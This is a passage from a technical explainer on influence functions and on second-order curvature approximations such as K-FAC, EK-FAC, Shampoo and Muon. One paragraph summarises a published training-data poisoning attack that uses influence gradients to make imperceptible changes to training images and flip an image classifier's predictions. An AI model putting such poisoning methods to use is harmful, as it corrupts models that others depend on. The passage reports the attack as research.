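Koh and Liang found it much faster to sample. They adapted LiSSA, an algorithm that Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, had designed for training convex models. LiSSA relies on a series for the inverse,

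$$H^{-1} = I + (I-H) + (I-H)^2 + \cdots,$$

which converges if every eigenvalue of $H$ is positive and at most 1. (One can scale the loss down to meet the upper limit.) If $H$ were the single number 0.5, the series would be $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \cdots$, which adds up to 2. Multiplying the series by $v$ gives a recursion that starts from $r_0 = v$:

$$r_j = v + (I-H)\,r_{j-1}.$$

Each round needs one Hessian-vector product. LiSSA replaces $H$ in each round with the Hessian of the loss on one randomly chosen training example, which equals $H$ on average. Koh and Liang repeated the recursion several times and averaged the results to reduce the noise.

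Small eigenvalues make the recursion slow. The two-parameter loss in the first section had eigenvalues of 6 and 2. Divided by ten, these become 0.6 and 0.2, and each round multiplies the remaining error by 0.4 in the steep direction and 0.8 in the shallow one. After ten rounds, the error is 0.004% in the steep direction and 9% in the shallow one. If the smallest eigenvalue is a thousandth of the largest, reducing the error in its direction to 1% takes about 4,600 rounds. A negative eigenvalue makes the error grow, which is why Koh and Liang added damping for models whose loss is not convex.

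The result is specific to one test gradient, so each new query requires running the recursion again. It also requires a dot product between the new $s_{\text{test}}$ and the gradient of every training example. Storing those gradients for reuse is rarely practical. For 390,000 examples and 14.7 million parameters, they would take up about 23 terabytes.

In *FastIF*, Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020) timed the procedure at this size on BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Finding the most influential examples for one query took more than two hours. They cut this to about a minute and a half by considering only the 1,000 training examples most similar to the query, choosing LiSSA settings that needed less computation, and using four graphics processors instead of one. But even a shortlist of the 5,000 most similar examples included only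 about 20% of the most influential ones, and a shortlist of 1,000 can't include more.

### Agreement with retraining

Koh and Liang first tested the formula on a logistic regression model with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They picked a test image that the model misclassified, took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on it, and retrained the model repeatedly, leaving out one of those images each time. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. LiSSA was also accurate with ten repeats of 5,000 rounds, which together draw fewer examples than the training set contains. Because Koh and Liang used the formula to choose the 500 images, the test could not reveal influential images that the formula had missed.

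A second comparison, on a model that distinguishes 1s from 7s, shows why the inverse Hessian matters. Without it, the influence of one image on another depends only on their labels, the model's errors on them and how much their pixels overlap. Pixel values are never negative, so every training image of a 7 appears to help the model recognize a test 7. The full formula identifies many training 7s as harmful. One of them is so different from the test image, by the model's measure, that including it in the training data makes the model less confident that the test image is a 7.

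The hardest test used a small convolutional neural network with 2,616 parameters and a tenth of the MNIST training data. After 500,000 training steps the network had not converged and its Hessian was not positive definite, so Koh and Liang added damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. To measure the actual changes, they retrained for 30,000 steps from the existing parameters rather than from scratch. The result therefore shows that the formula can predict how one solution shifts, but a deep network trained from scratch may reach a different one.

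They also tried a loss without second derivatives. A support vector machine, another kind of classifier, uses the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-s)$, where $s$ measures how clearly the model gets an example right. Its graph is two straight lines that meet at a corner. The curvature is zero on both lines, so it contains no information about how close an example is to the corner, and the formula greatly overestimated the effect of removing examples. Koh and Liang kept the trained model but computed influence with a smooth substitute,

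$$t\log\big(1+e^{(1-s)/t}\big),$$

which approaches the hinge loss as $t$ shrinks. The correlation with actual retraining was 0.95 at $t = 0.001$ and 0.91 at $t = 0.1$.

### Explaining and debugging models

The paper's applications all used models with a convex training problem. Some were simple classifiers. The one large neural network, Inception v3, had every layer frozen except the last, so training it was equivalent to logistic regression on fixed features.

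The first application compared Inception with a support vector machine on telling dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. Both correctly classified the same picture of a clownfish, but influence functions showed that they had done so in different ways. For the support vector machine, influence fell to almost nothing as distance in raw pixels grew. Nearby fish were mostly helpful and nearby dogs mostly harmful. Pixel distance mattered much less for Inception. Its two most helpful images suggested that it had picked up the distinctive features of clownfish, and some dogs that looked very different from the test fish were also among the most helpful images.

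Koh and Liang then used influence to attack a model through its training data. Differentiating the influence formula with respect to the pixels of a training image shows which small changes would most increase the loss on a chosen test image. They changed the pixels in that direction, retrained the last layer and repeated this up to 100 times, with a separate attack for each test image. Before the attacks, the frozen Inception model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction on 335 of those 591, or 57%. Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. In a further experiment, a single altered image flipped the predictions on 16 of 30 pictures of Koh's dog.

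The changes were too small to see and smaller than the rounding in an ordinary image file with 8 bits per colour, so an attacker would have to supply unrounded pixel values. Koh and Liang also expected such attacks to become harder with more training data.

To test influence functions for debugging, Koh and Liang trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using records of 20,000 patients with 127 features each. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so that three of the remaining four were readmissions. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficients did not reveal the cause, because 14 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. Koh and Liang then computed the influence of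 each training patient on the prediction for a randomly chosen child whom the model got wrong. The four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patients on the list. The child who had not been readmitted made the prediction better, and the other three made it worse.

The last application was finding wrong labels without using any test data. Koh and Liang ranked training examples by self-influence, the estimated increase in the loss on an example when that example is removed from training. A mislabelled example tends to score highly because its label conflicts with the rest of the data. They flipped the labels of 10% of the 4,147 emails in a spam dataset, then simulated a person checking emails in order and correcting the flipped ones. Ranking by self-influence found the errors faster than ranking by training loss, and both did better than a random order.

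### Scaling to 300 million parameters

Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, removed the need to solve for the inverse again at every query. Their method uses Arnoldi iteration, a technique from 1951 for finding the largest eigenvalues of a matrix. It starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by $H$, which stretches the vector most in the directions of greatest curvature. After each multiplication it subtracts the part that lies along earlier vectors. About 200 multiplications give good estimates of the leading eigenvectors $e_1, \dots, e_k$ and their eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_k$, and the inverse-Hessian product in the influence formula becomes a short sum:

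$$\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\big(e_i^\top \nabla L(z_{\text{test}})\big)\big(e_i^\top \nabla L(z)\big)}{\lambda_i}.$$

The eigenvectors need computing only once. Each gradient then shrinks to $k$ numbers, so with $k = 10$ the gradients for 100 million training examples would fit in 4 gigabytes.

The largest model they tried was a vision transformer with 300 million parameters, which classifies images using the same kind of architecture as a language model. Finding its top 200 eigenvalues took 15 hours on one four-core TPU, Google's specialized AI chip. According to Grosse and colleagues, no one had used influence functions at a larger scale before their own work in 2023.

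The method keeps the largest eigenvalues of $H$, but the inverse divides by them, so these directions count least in the influence formula, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. In the two-parameter example, keeping only the larger eigenvalue would discard the direction in which the minimum moves most easily. Schioppa and colleagues answer that errors along shallow directions barely affect the training loss, and that noise in the estimated Hessian is most damaging there. On a network small enough for an exact Hessian, their approximation found mislabelled images better than the exact inverse did, probably because the exact inverse divides by eigenvalues close to zero. This supports dropping some directions, but errors that barely affect the training loss could still have a large effect on a particular query.

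Their tests also raise the question of how much the curvature contributes. The table shows results for a network with 800,000 parameters, trained on MNIST with 20% of the labels wrong. Average precision is 100 when self-influence ranks every mislabelled image above every correctly labelled one. Random projection and TracIn both ignore curvature. Random projection compares gradients along random directions, and TracIn adds up gradient products from several points during training.

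| Method | Uses curvature | Scoring time (seconds) | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA, 10 rounds | yes | 4,900 | 95.0 |
| Arnoldi, 100 directions | yes | 1.9 | 92.9 |
| Random projection, 100 directions | no | 1.9 | 93.9 |
| TracIn, 10 checkpoints | no | 42 | 98.7 |

Arnoldi was thousands of times faster than LiSSA at scoring, not counting a one-off search for eigenvectors that took about six minutes. It was almost as accurate as LiSSA, but the best method used no curvature.

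In machine translation, however, Arnoldi was better than random projection at finding deliberately mismatched German–English sentence pairs, with an average precision of 54.4 against 31.3. Schioppa and colleagues then used Arnoldi to score 100 million noisy sentence pairs from the web and trained a model on the 10% with the lowest self-influence. The model scored 30.8 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 28.6 when they selected the data using random projection and 17.8 with no filtering.

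On the 300-million-parameter vision transformer, Arnoldi was only slightly better than random projection at finding mislabelled images. Schioppa and colleagues suggested that accounting for curvature might be unnecessary for that task and model. They also had to discard negative eigenvalues, because training had ended at a saddle point rather than a minimum, so the loss curved downward in some directions.

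## Curvature approximations built to speed up training

The most computationally demanding step in an influence estimate is multiplying a gradient by the inverse of a curvature matrix. Some training methods need the same product at every step, so researchers trying to speed up training had been looking since the 1980s for approximations to the Hessian that were easier to compute with. K-FAC and EK-FAC came out of that work.

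### Newton's method

Most networks learn by some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD estimates the gradient from a small random batch of training examples, multiplies it by a step size and subtracts the result from the parameters.

Gradient descent uses a single step size for every direction. The two-parameter loss in the first section has a curvature of 6 in its steep direction and 2 in its shallow one. A step size of 1/6 removes the error in the steep direction in one step but leaves two thirds of the error in the shallow direction, and any step size above 1/3 makes the steep error grow. If the two curvatures differ by a factor of a thousand, a step size that suits the steep direction needs thousands of steps in the shallow one, for the same reason that LiSSA was slow. Grosse's 2017 lecture *Scalable natural gradient using probabilistic models of backprop* describes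 the loss surfaces of real networks as stretched by a factor of millions.

Newton's method adjusts the step to the curvature. It approximates the loss near the current parameters by a quadratic,

$$J(\theta + \delta) \approx J(\theta) + \nabla J^\top \delta + \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta,$$

and jumps to the minimum of that quadratic:

$$\delta = -H^{-1}\nabla J.$$

As in the influence formula, the inverse Hessian divides the gradient's component along each eigenvector by the curvature in that direction. The two-parameter loss is quadratic, so one step reaches the minimum. At the point $(1, 0)$ the gradient is $(4, 2)$. Multiplying it by the inverse Hessian gives $(1, 0)$, and subtracting that from the parameters gives the minimum at $(0, 0)$.

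Newton's method fails where the loss curves downward. Suppose the loss in some direction is $-\tfrac12\theta^2$, which has a peak at zero. At $\theta = 0.5$ the slope is $-0.5$ and the curvature is $-1$, so the Newton step is $-0.5$, which moves $\theta$ to the peak. The loss of a neural network also has many saddle points, and Newton's method tends to converge to them.

### The Gauss-Newton Hessian

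One remedy is to drop the part of the Hessian that can be negative. A network's loss depends on its parameters in two stages. The parameters determine the outputs $o$, which in a language model are one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the loss then compares these outputs with the token that actually came next. By the chain rule, the Hessian splits into two terms:

$$H = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial o}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial o^2}\, \frac{\partial o}{\partial\theta}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_k}\, \frac{\partial^2 o_k}{\partial\theta^2}\right].$$

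Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. The first term, the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$, treats the outputs as linear in the parameters, so it includes only the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs. The usual losses are convex in the outputs, so $G$ has no negative eigenvalues.

The discarded term contains the curvature of the network itself, weighted by the prediction errors $\partial L/\partial o_k$. It vanishes if the model predicts every training example perfectly. A language model can't do that because much of what people write is unpredictable, but the errors can still cancel on average.

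### The natural gradient and the Fisher matrix

Shun-ichi Amari arrived at a closely related method in 1998 by considering how to measure the distance between two models. SGD measures it by how much the parameters change, which can be a poor guide to how much the predictions change. Moving the mean of a normal distribution by 1 barely changes the distribution if its standard deviation is 10, but changes it almost entirely if the standard deviation is 0.1.

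The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference between the distributions themselves, as the average difference between the log-probabilities they assign to data drawn from one of them. In the example it is 0.005 for the wide distribution and 50 for the narrow one. Grosse compares the parameters to a map, which distorts distances, and the model's predictions to the globe.

For a small change $\delta$ in a network's parameters, the average KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix:

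$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)^\top\right].$$

The inputs $x$ come from the training data and the labels $y$ from the model's own predictions. For a language model, $x$ is the preceding text and $y$ the next token. This is the matrix from the robust statistics section, applied to predictions of $y$ given $x$.

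For a given small change in predictions, the loss falls fastest in the direction $-F^{-1}\nabla J$, which has the form of a Newton step with $F$ in place of $H$. The vector $F^{-1}\nabla J$ is called the natural gradient.

For most networks in use, the Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices are identical. A language model turns its outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, and its loss is the cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the correct token $y$:

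$$p_k = \frac{e^{o_k}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y.$$

The gradient of $L$ with respect to the outputs is $p - e_y$, where $e_y$ has a 1 in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere. The second derivative is

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial o^2} = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top,$$

which does not contain $y$. If one draws $y$ from $p$ and averages the outer product $(p-e_y)(p-e_y)^\top$, the result is also $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. Passing both back through the network gives $F = G$. The same identity holds for squared error and for a broad class of other losses, as Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, explain.

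The average of $p - e_y$ over labels drawn from $p$ is zero, so the term that separates $G$ from the full Hessian averages to zero when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies of the data, even if no single token is predictable. According to *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), the natural gradient and Newton's method should therefore behave almost identically near an ideal optimum. They can differ farther away from it.

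### Why the labels must come from the model

Computing $F$ from the training labels gives the "empirical Fisher", which can be very different from the true $F$. The empirical Fisher is convenient because ordinary training already produces the gradients used to compute it.

Suppose that a model chooses between two possible next tokens and gives the first a probability of 0.9. With a single output, the gradient is $-0.1$ if the label is the first token and $0.9$ if it is the second, and the true curvature of the loss is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. Averaging the squared gradient over different sources of labels gives:

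| Source of the labels | Average squared gradient |
|---|---|
| The model's own probabilities (90:10) | 0.09 |
| Data in which the first token always follows | 0.01 |
| Data in which the two tokens are equally common | 0.41 |

The Fisher matrix must be computed with labels sampled from the model's own predictions. The empirical Fisher uses the training labels instead, so its gradients shrink as the model's errors shrink, and a model that fits its data very well appears to have almost no curvature. In a linear regression example, Kunstner and colleagues found that the empirical Fisher distorted the gradient so badly that the updates were worse than those of plain gradient descent.

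Kunstner and colleagues also note that the name "empirical Fisher" causes confusion. Many statisticians use it for the matrix with training inputs and sampled labels, which machine-learning researchers usually call the Fisher. Some programmers have reimplemented K-FAC with the training labels, by mistake or for convenience. Such methods often work well anyway, and Kunstner and colleagues suggest that they may adapt to gradient noise instead of curvature.

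Sampling the labels requires an additional backward pass, which works back through the layers to find gradients. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, found that one pass with sampled labels gave good enough estimates.

### Damping

Neither $G$ nor $F$ can safely be inverted as it stands. Eigenvalues at or near zero produce enormous steps, and the quadratic approximation is reliable only close to the current parameters. The usual solution is damping, which adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue:

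$$\delta = -(F + \lambda I)^{-1}\nabla J.$$

In a direction with a slope of 0.01 and a curvature of 0.001, the undamped step is 10, but damping of $\lambda = 0.1$ reduces it to about 0.1. In a direction where the slope and curvature are both 6, the same damping only reduces the step from 1 to 0.98. Directions with curvature far below $\lambda$ behave as if their curvature were $\lambda$, so heavy damping erases the differences in curvature between shallow directions.

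Martens and Grosse compare a powerful second-order method to a racing car, which needs a better control system than an ordinary car to stay on the road. They adjust $\lambda$ every five steps, using the ratio of the actual decrease in the loss to the decrease predicted by the quadratic. If the ratio is above 3/4, the quadratic is reliable and they cut $\lambda$ by about 23%. If it is below 1/4, they raise $\lambda$ by about 29%.

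### Deriving K-FAC

Martens had already made natural-gradient steps practical without storing the matrix. His 2010 method, Hessian-free optimization, used conjugate gradient, the iterative solver from the previous section. It typically trained a network in about 100 updates, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for methods that used only the diagonal of the curvature matrix. But each update could take hundreds of conjugate-gradient iterations, each requiring as much computation as an ordinary gradient. Martens and Grosse, both then at the University of Toronto, wanted equally powerful updates from a matrix they could invert directly.

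K-FAC starts from the structure of a layer. A layer with weight matrix $W$ receives a vector of inputs $a$ and computes $s = Wa$. Let $g = \partial L/\partial s$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $s$, which this section calls the output gradient. The weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies input $a_j$ and adds the result to $s_i$, so its gradient is $g_i a_j$. The gradient for the whole layer is the outer product

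$$\nabla_W L = g a^\top.$$

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but 2,000 numbers determine its gradient on a single example. (In a language model, this holds at each token position.)

The Kronecker product puts this structure into matrix form. For two matrices $A$ and $B$, the product $A \otimes B$ replaces each entry $A_{ij}$ with the block $A_{ij}B$:

$$A \otimes B = \begin{pmatrix} A_{11}B & A_{12}B & \cdots \\ A_{21}B & A_{22}B & \cdots \\ \vdots & \vdots & \ddots \end{pmatrix}.$$

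Stacking the columns of $ga^\top$ into one long vector gives $a \otimes g$. The layer's own block of the Fisher matrix is then exactly

$$F_W = \mathbb{E}\left[(a \otimes g)(a \otimes g)^\top\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top \otimes gg^\top\right].$$

K-FAC now makes two approximations. It treats the gradients of different layers as uncorrelated, which leaves one block per layer and sets everything else to zero. Within each block, it replaces the expectation of the Kronecker product by the product of the expectations:

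$$\mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top \otimes gg^\top\right] \approx \mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top\right] \otimes \mathbb{E}\left[gg^\top\right] = A \otimes B.$$

For a pair of weights, this amounts to

$$\mathbb{E}[a_j a_{j'}\, g_i g_{i'}] \approx \mathbb{E}[a_j a_{j'}]\;\mathbb{E}[g_i g_{i'}].$$

The approximation is exact if a layer's inputs are statistically independent of its output gradients. Sampling the labels from the model guarantees only that the average output gradient is zero for any given input text. This makes $a$ and $g$ uncorrelated, but the size of $g$ may still depend on $a$. Martens and Grosse call the step a major approximation that is unlikely to become exact under realistic assumptions. They proved that it would be exact if inputs and output gradients jointly followed a normal distribution, but knew of no reason to expect this. On a small digit classifier, the approximate matrix reproduced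 the coarse structure of the real one.

The reward is that the inverse splits into two small inverses:

$$(A \otimes B)^{-1} = A^{-1} \otimes B^{-1}.$$

If $V$ is a gradient arranged in the same shape as $W$, multiplying it by the inverse curvature only requires one small matrix on each side:

$$B^{-1}\, V A^{-1}.$$

The table gives the savings for the 1,000-by-1,000 layer.

| | Full block | Two K-FAC factors |
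|---|---|---|
| Entries | 10¹² | 2 million |
| Storage at four bytes per entry | 4 terabytes | 8 megabytes |
| Operations to invert, roughly | 10¹⁸ | 2 billion |

A network of ten such layers would have a full Fisher matrix of $10^{14}$ entries, and K-FAC would represent it with 20 million.

Ignoring the connections between layers distorts the matrix more than its inverse. In the same classifier, the full Kronecker approximation had substantial entries far from the diagonal blocks, but the entries of its inverse were concentrated in the blocks for single layers and neighbouring layers. Keeping only one block per layer therefore approximated the matrix rather poorly but approximated the inverse, which both optimizers and influence estimates use, reasonably well. Martens and Grosse also built a version that links neighbouring layers. It made 25% to 40% more progress per step, but it was more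 complicated and its steps took longer, so they thought the simpler version was probably the better choice.

Damping complicates the inverse, because $A \otimes B + \lambda I$ is no longer a single Kronecker product. Martens and Grosse add damping to each factor instead:

$$\left(A + \pi\sqrt{\lambda}\, I\right) \otimes \left(B + \frac{\sqrt{\lambda}}{\pi}\, I\right),$$

where $\pi$ balances the average sizes of the two factors. Expanding this product gives the desired matrix plus two unwanted terms. It often worked better than the exact version, for reasons they found "somewhat mysterious". They also had to rescale each proposed step using a product with the exact Fisher matrix. Without the rescaling, the steps failed to lower the loss at all unless the damping was very strong.

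Tom Heskes had proposed a similar factorization in 2000. Martens and Grosse call his method the closest to theirs but argue that its fixed, hand-set damping could not produce good updates. Unlike Heskes, they also estimated $B$ from sampled labels, which suits networks with many outputs, and added a form of momentum, which carries part of each step into the next.

### Correcting the eigenvalues

George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, kept K-FAC's eigenvectors and replaced its eigenvalues. Write the eigendecompositions of the two factors as

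$$A = U_A S_A U_A^\top, \qquad B = U_B S_B U_B^\top,$$

where the columns of $U_A$ and $U_B$ are eigenvectors and the diagonal matrices $S_A$ and $S_B$ contain the eigenvalues. Then

$$A \otimes B = Q\,(S_A \otimes S_B)\,Q^\top, \qquad \text{where } Q = U_A \otimes U_B.$$

Each eigenvalue of the K-FAC matrix is thus an eigenvalue of $A$ multiplied by an eigenvalue of $B$. In the 1,000-by-1,000 layer, the 2,000 eigenvalues of $A$ and $B$ determine all one million eigenvalues of the K-FAC matrix, and there is no reason to expect the true curvatures to follow this pattern.

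The Fisher matrix is an average of squared gradients, so its curvature in a direction $q_i$ is the average squared gradient in that direction. EK-FAC measures this directly for every column $q_i$ of $Q$:

$$s_i^\star = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(q_i^\top \nabla_W L\right)^2\right],$$

with the gradient written as a vector. The cost is one additional pass over the data, as Sindlinger and colleagues note, and one stored number per weight.

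George and colleagues proved that no other eigenvalues fit better with these eigenvectors. Let $D$ be any diagonal matrix of candidate eigenvalues. Measure the error by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating a matrix does not change this norm, so

$$\lVert F_W - QDQ^\top \rVert = \lVert Q^\top F_W Q - D \rVert.$$

$D$ affects only the diagonal entries on the right-hand side, so the error is smallest when $D$ equals the diagonal of $Q^\top F_W Q$, whose entries are the $s_i^\star$. K-FAC's eigenvalues are another choice of $D$, so EK-FAC's error is never larger than K-FAC's. This theorem covers the matrix but not its inverse, and George and colleagues caution that a better approximation of the matrix does not guarantee a better step.

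Damping is also simpler in EK-FAC, which rotates the gradient into the eigenvector directions, divides each component by $s_i^\star + \lambda$ and rotates the result back.

### A case with two inputs

The two methods can give different results, for example in a layer with two inputs and two outputs. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In the first, the layer's input is $(2, 0)$ and its output gradient is $(1, 0)$. In the second, the input is $(0, 1)$ and the output gradient is $(0, 1)$. The output gradient has a random sign in both cases, so its average is zero, as it is with sampled labels in a real network.

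The two factors are

$$A = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Because the eigenvectors are the coordinate axes, each eigenvector of $A \otimes B$ corresponds to one of the four weights. K-FAC multiplies the eigenvalues of the factors, which gives $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ for both weights from input 1 and $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ for both weights from input 2.

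The true eigenvalues are the average squared gradients of the four weights. The weight from input 1 to output 1 has a gradient of $\pm 2$ half the time and zero otherwise, so its eigenvalue is $\tfrac12 \times 4 = 2$. The gradient of the weight from input 1 to output 2 is always zero, because input 1 is zero whenever output 2 has a nonzero gradient. The table shows all four eigenvalues, with damping of 0.1 in the inverses.

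| Weight | K-FAC eigenvalue | True and EK-FAC eigenvalue | K-FAC inverse | EK-FAC inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Input 1 to output 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.91 | 10 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 2.86 | 10 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.86 | 1.67 |

K-FAC takes into account that input 1 is often large and that output 2 often has a gradient, but its averaging discards the fact that the two never occur together. No training example constrains the weight between them, so a small push should move it a long way, and K-FAC underestimates that movement by a factor of 11. The figure of 10 is 1 divided by the damping of 0.1, so halving the damping would double it.

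EK-FAC recovers the exact curvature here only because the eigenvectors it uses are also eigenvectors of the exact curvature. The two eigenvalues of $B$ are equal, so any two perpendicular directions could be used as its eigenvectors. If the pair used here were rotated by 45 degrees, the average squared gradients along the new directions would be 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.25, and EK-FAC would return the same matrix as K-FAC.

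### How much faster training became

Martens and Grosse tested K-FAC on three deep autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The images were handwritten digits, curves and faces. These networks were a standard benchmark for optimizers because they were hard to train. Martens and Grosse compared K-FAC with a version of SGD with momentum that other researchers had tuned for the same problems, and ran both methods on one computer with a single graphics processor.

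K-FAC needed orders of magnitude fewer steps than SGD. Its steps took longer, mostly because Martens and Grosse increased the batch size exponentially, from 1,000 examples to the whole training set by step 500, while SGD used batches of 250 or 500. K-FAC was still much faster in elapsed time, although they plotted the results without saying how many times faster it was. Without its momentum, K-FAC was not significantly faster than SGD. They measured error only on the training images, so the experiment did not test how well the networks handled new images.

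Grosse and Martens (2016) extended the method to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image, in *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers*. A filter's gradient is a sum over positions, so the outer-product argument no longer applies directly. They recovered a Kronecker product by assuming that the statistics are the same at every position and that output gradients at different positions are uncorrelated. Measurements on two trained networks largely supported the second assumption, but this depended on max-pooling, a common operation that keeps only the largest value in each small region. The correlations became much stronger when they replaced max-pooling with averaging.

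They compared the method with SGD on two image collections: CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects) and SVHN (house numbers). The times are for a single graphics processor.

| Target | K-FAC for convolutions | SGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 19% test error | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, 6% training error | 4 minutes | 30 minutes |
| SVHN, 2.78% test error | 120 minutes | not reached in 250 minutes |

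SGD was a strong baseline here because others had optimized the code and network designs for it. K-FAC's advantage over SGD was smaller on test images than on training images. K-FAC's test error on CIFAR-10 levelled off at 18.5% with batches of 512. Batches of 128 lowered it to 16% but reduced the training error much more slowly.

George and colleagues then compared EK-FAC with three other optimizers, K-FAC, SGD and Adam, on the digit autoencoder. EK-FAC reduced the training loss in fewer passes through the data than the others. A version that kept a running average of the eigenvalues was also faster than K-FAC in elapsed time, while the basic version only matched it. On one of two convolutional networks, K-FAC with smaller batches matched EK-FAC in elapsed time. The experiments used training labels instead of sampled ones, so they tested EK-FAC as an approximation to the empirical Fisher.

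### Large batches

K-FAC seemed best suited to training on many processors. Such training usually splits a large batch among the processors, and a larger batch gives a less noisy gradient. SGD soon stops benefiting from larger batches, because once the noise is small, curvature limits the size of its steps. A method that corrects for curvature should benefit from larger batches than SGD can. On the digit autoencoder, K-FAC's progress per step grew more than in proportion to the batch size, whereas SGD's grew much less.

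Grosse and Martens tested this on their convolutional networks, using batches of 4,096 images for both methods, and report that K-FAC needed 10 to 20 times fewer updates than SGD. Counting updates was a stand-in for training on many machines, because it ignored the time each update took. A later version, developed with Jimmy Ba, ran on four graphics processors and reserved one for K-FAC's extra computations so the others did not have to wait.

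However, networks trained with very large batches performed worse on new images under both methods. Using fewer updates helps only if the network is as good and each update doesn't take too much computation.

### Why Adam remained the standard

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient and divides that parameter's step by the square root of this average. It stores two numbers per parameter and ignores interactions between parameters. AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, is still the standard for training language models, according to *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026).

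Adam became more widely used than K-FAC without outperforming it in the experiments above. EK-FAC was faster than Adam on the autoencoder, and in the 2016 tests Adam was no better than well-tuned SGD. But none of those experiments involved a language model, and K-FAC had practical disadvantages that probably mattered more as networks grew.

The factors and their inverses take a lot of computation, and they go out of date as the parameters change. Martens and Grosse recomputed the inverses only every 20 steps. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) points out that the approximation can drift from the real curvature between updates. George and colleagues measured this drift in one layer of the autoencoder and found that K-FAC's eigenvalues soon diverged from the true ones, so they re-estimated the eigenvalues in EK-FAC at every step. An influence analysis avoids this problem because the trained parameters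 no longer change, so it can compute the curvature once and spend far longer on it.

K-FAC also takes more work to set up. Its performance depends heavily on the damping and the step size, and each new type of layer needs its own derivation, whereas Adam works on any parameter regardless of its layer. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) dates the K-FAC version for recurrent networks to 2018 and the one for transformers, the architecture of today's language models, to 2023.

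### Shampoo, SOAP and Muon

Some later optimizers that treat a layer's weights as a matrix avoid some of these difficulties. Shampoo, from 2018, also multiplies the gradient matrix by one small matrix on each side. It builds those matrices from past gradients alone, so it doesn't need sampled labels or the layer's inputs. AlgoPerf, a competition for training algorithms, had two tracks, and Shampoo won the one in which entrants could tune their settings.

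SOAP, from 2024, runs Adam along the eigenvectors of Shampoo's two matrices. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes this as running AdamW in a rotated space. In 2018, George and colleagues had suggested doing much the same with K-FAC's eigenvectors, but left it for future work.

Muon, also from 2024, takes a running average of the gradient matrix and makes all of its singular values approximately equal, without estimating curvature. The singular values are the amounts by which a matrix stretches space along certain perpendicular directions. If they were 10 and 0.1, both would become about 1, so a few dominant directions no longer determine the step. As *Do Pretraining Optimizer Gains Transfer to KL Distillation?* (2026) explains, the published recipe uses Muon only for the matrices in the hidden layers and AdamW for the token embeddings and the output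 layer.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) lists developers' claimed speed-ups over AdamW of 1.4 times for SOAP and 2 times for Muon. Muon has the strongest record in practice, since it has been used to train the Kimi K2 line of large language models.

Gains per step can still shrink when measured by training time. *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025) trained a model that generates data by removing noise and found that SOAP and Muon reached a loss 18% lower than AdamW's after the same number of steps. But each pass through the data took 1.72 times as long with SOAP, and 1.45 times as long with Muon, as with AdamW. Measured by time, Muon did best, and SOAP converged no faster than AdamW, although it reached a lower final loss. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) also reports that Shampoo and SOAP need significantly more memory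 than AdamW, and that Adam-style optimizers are still the most common in language model pretraining.

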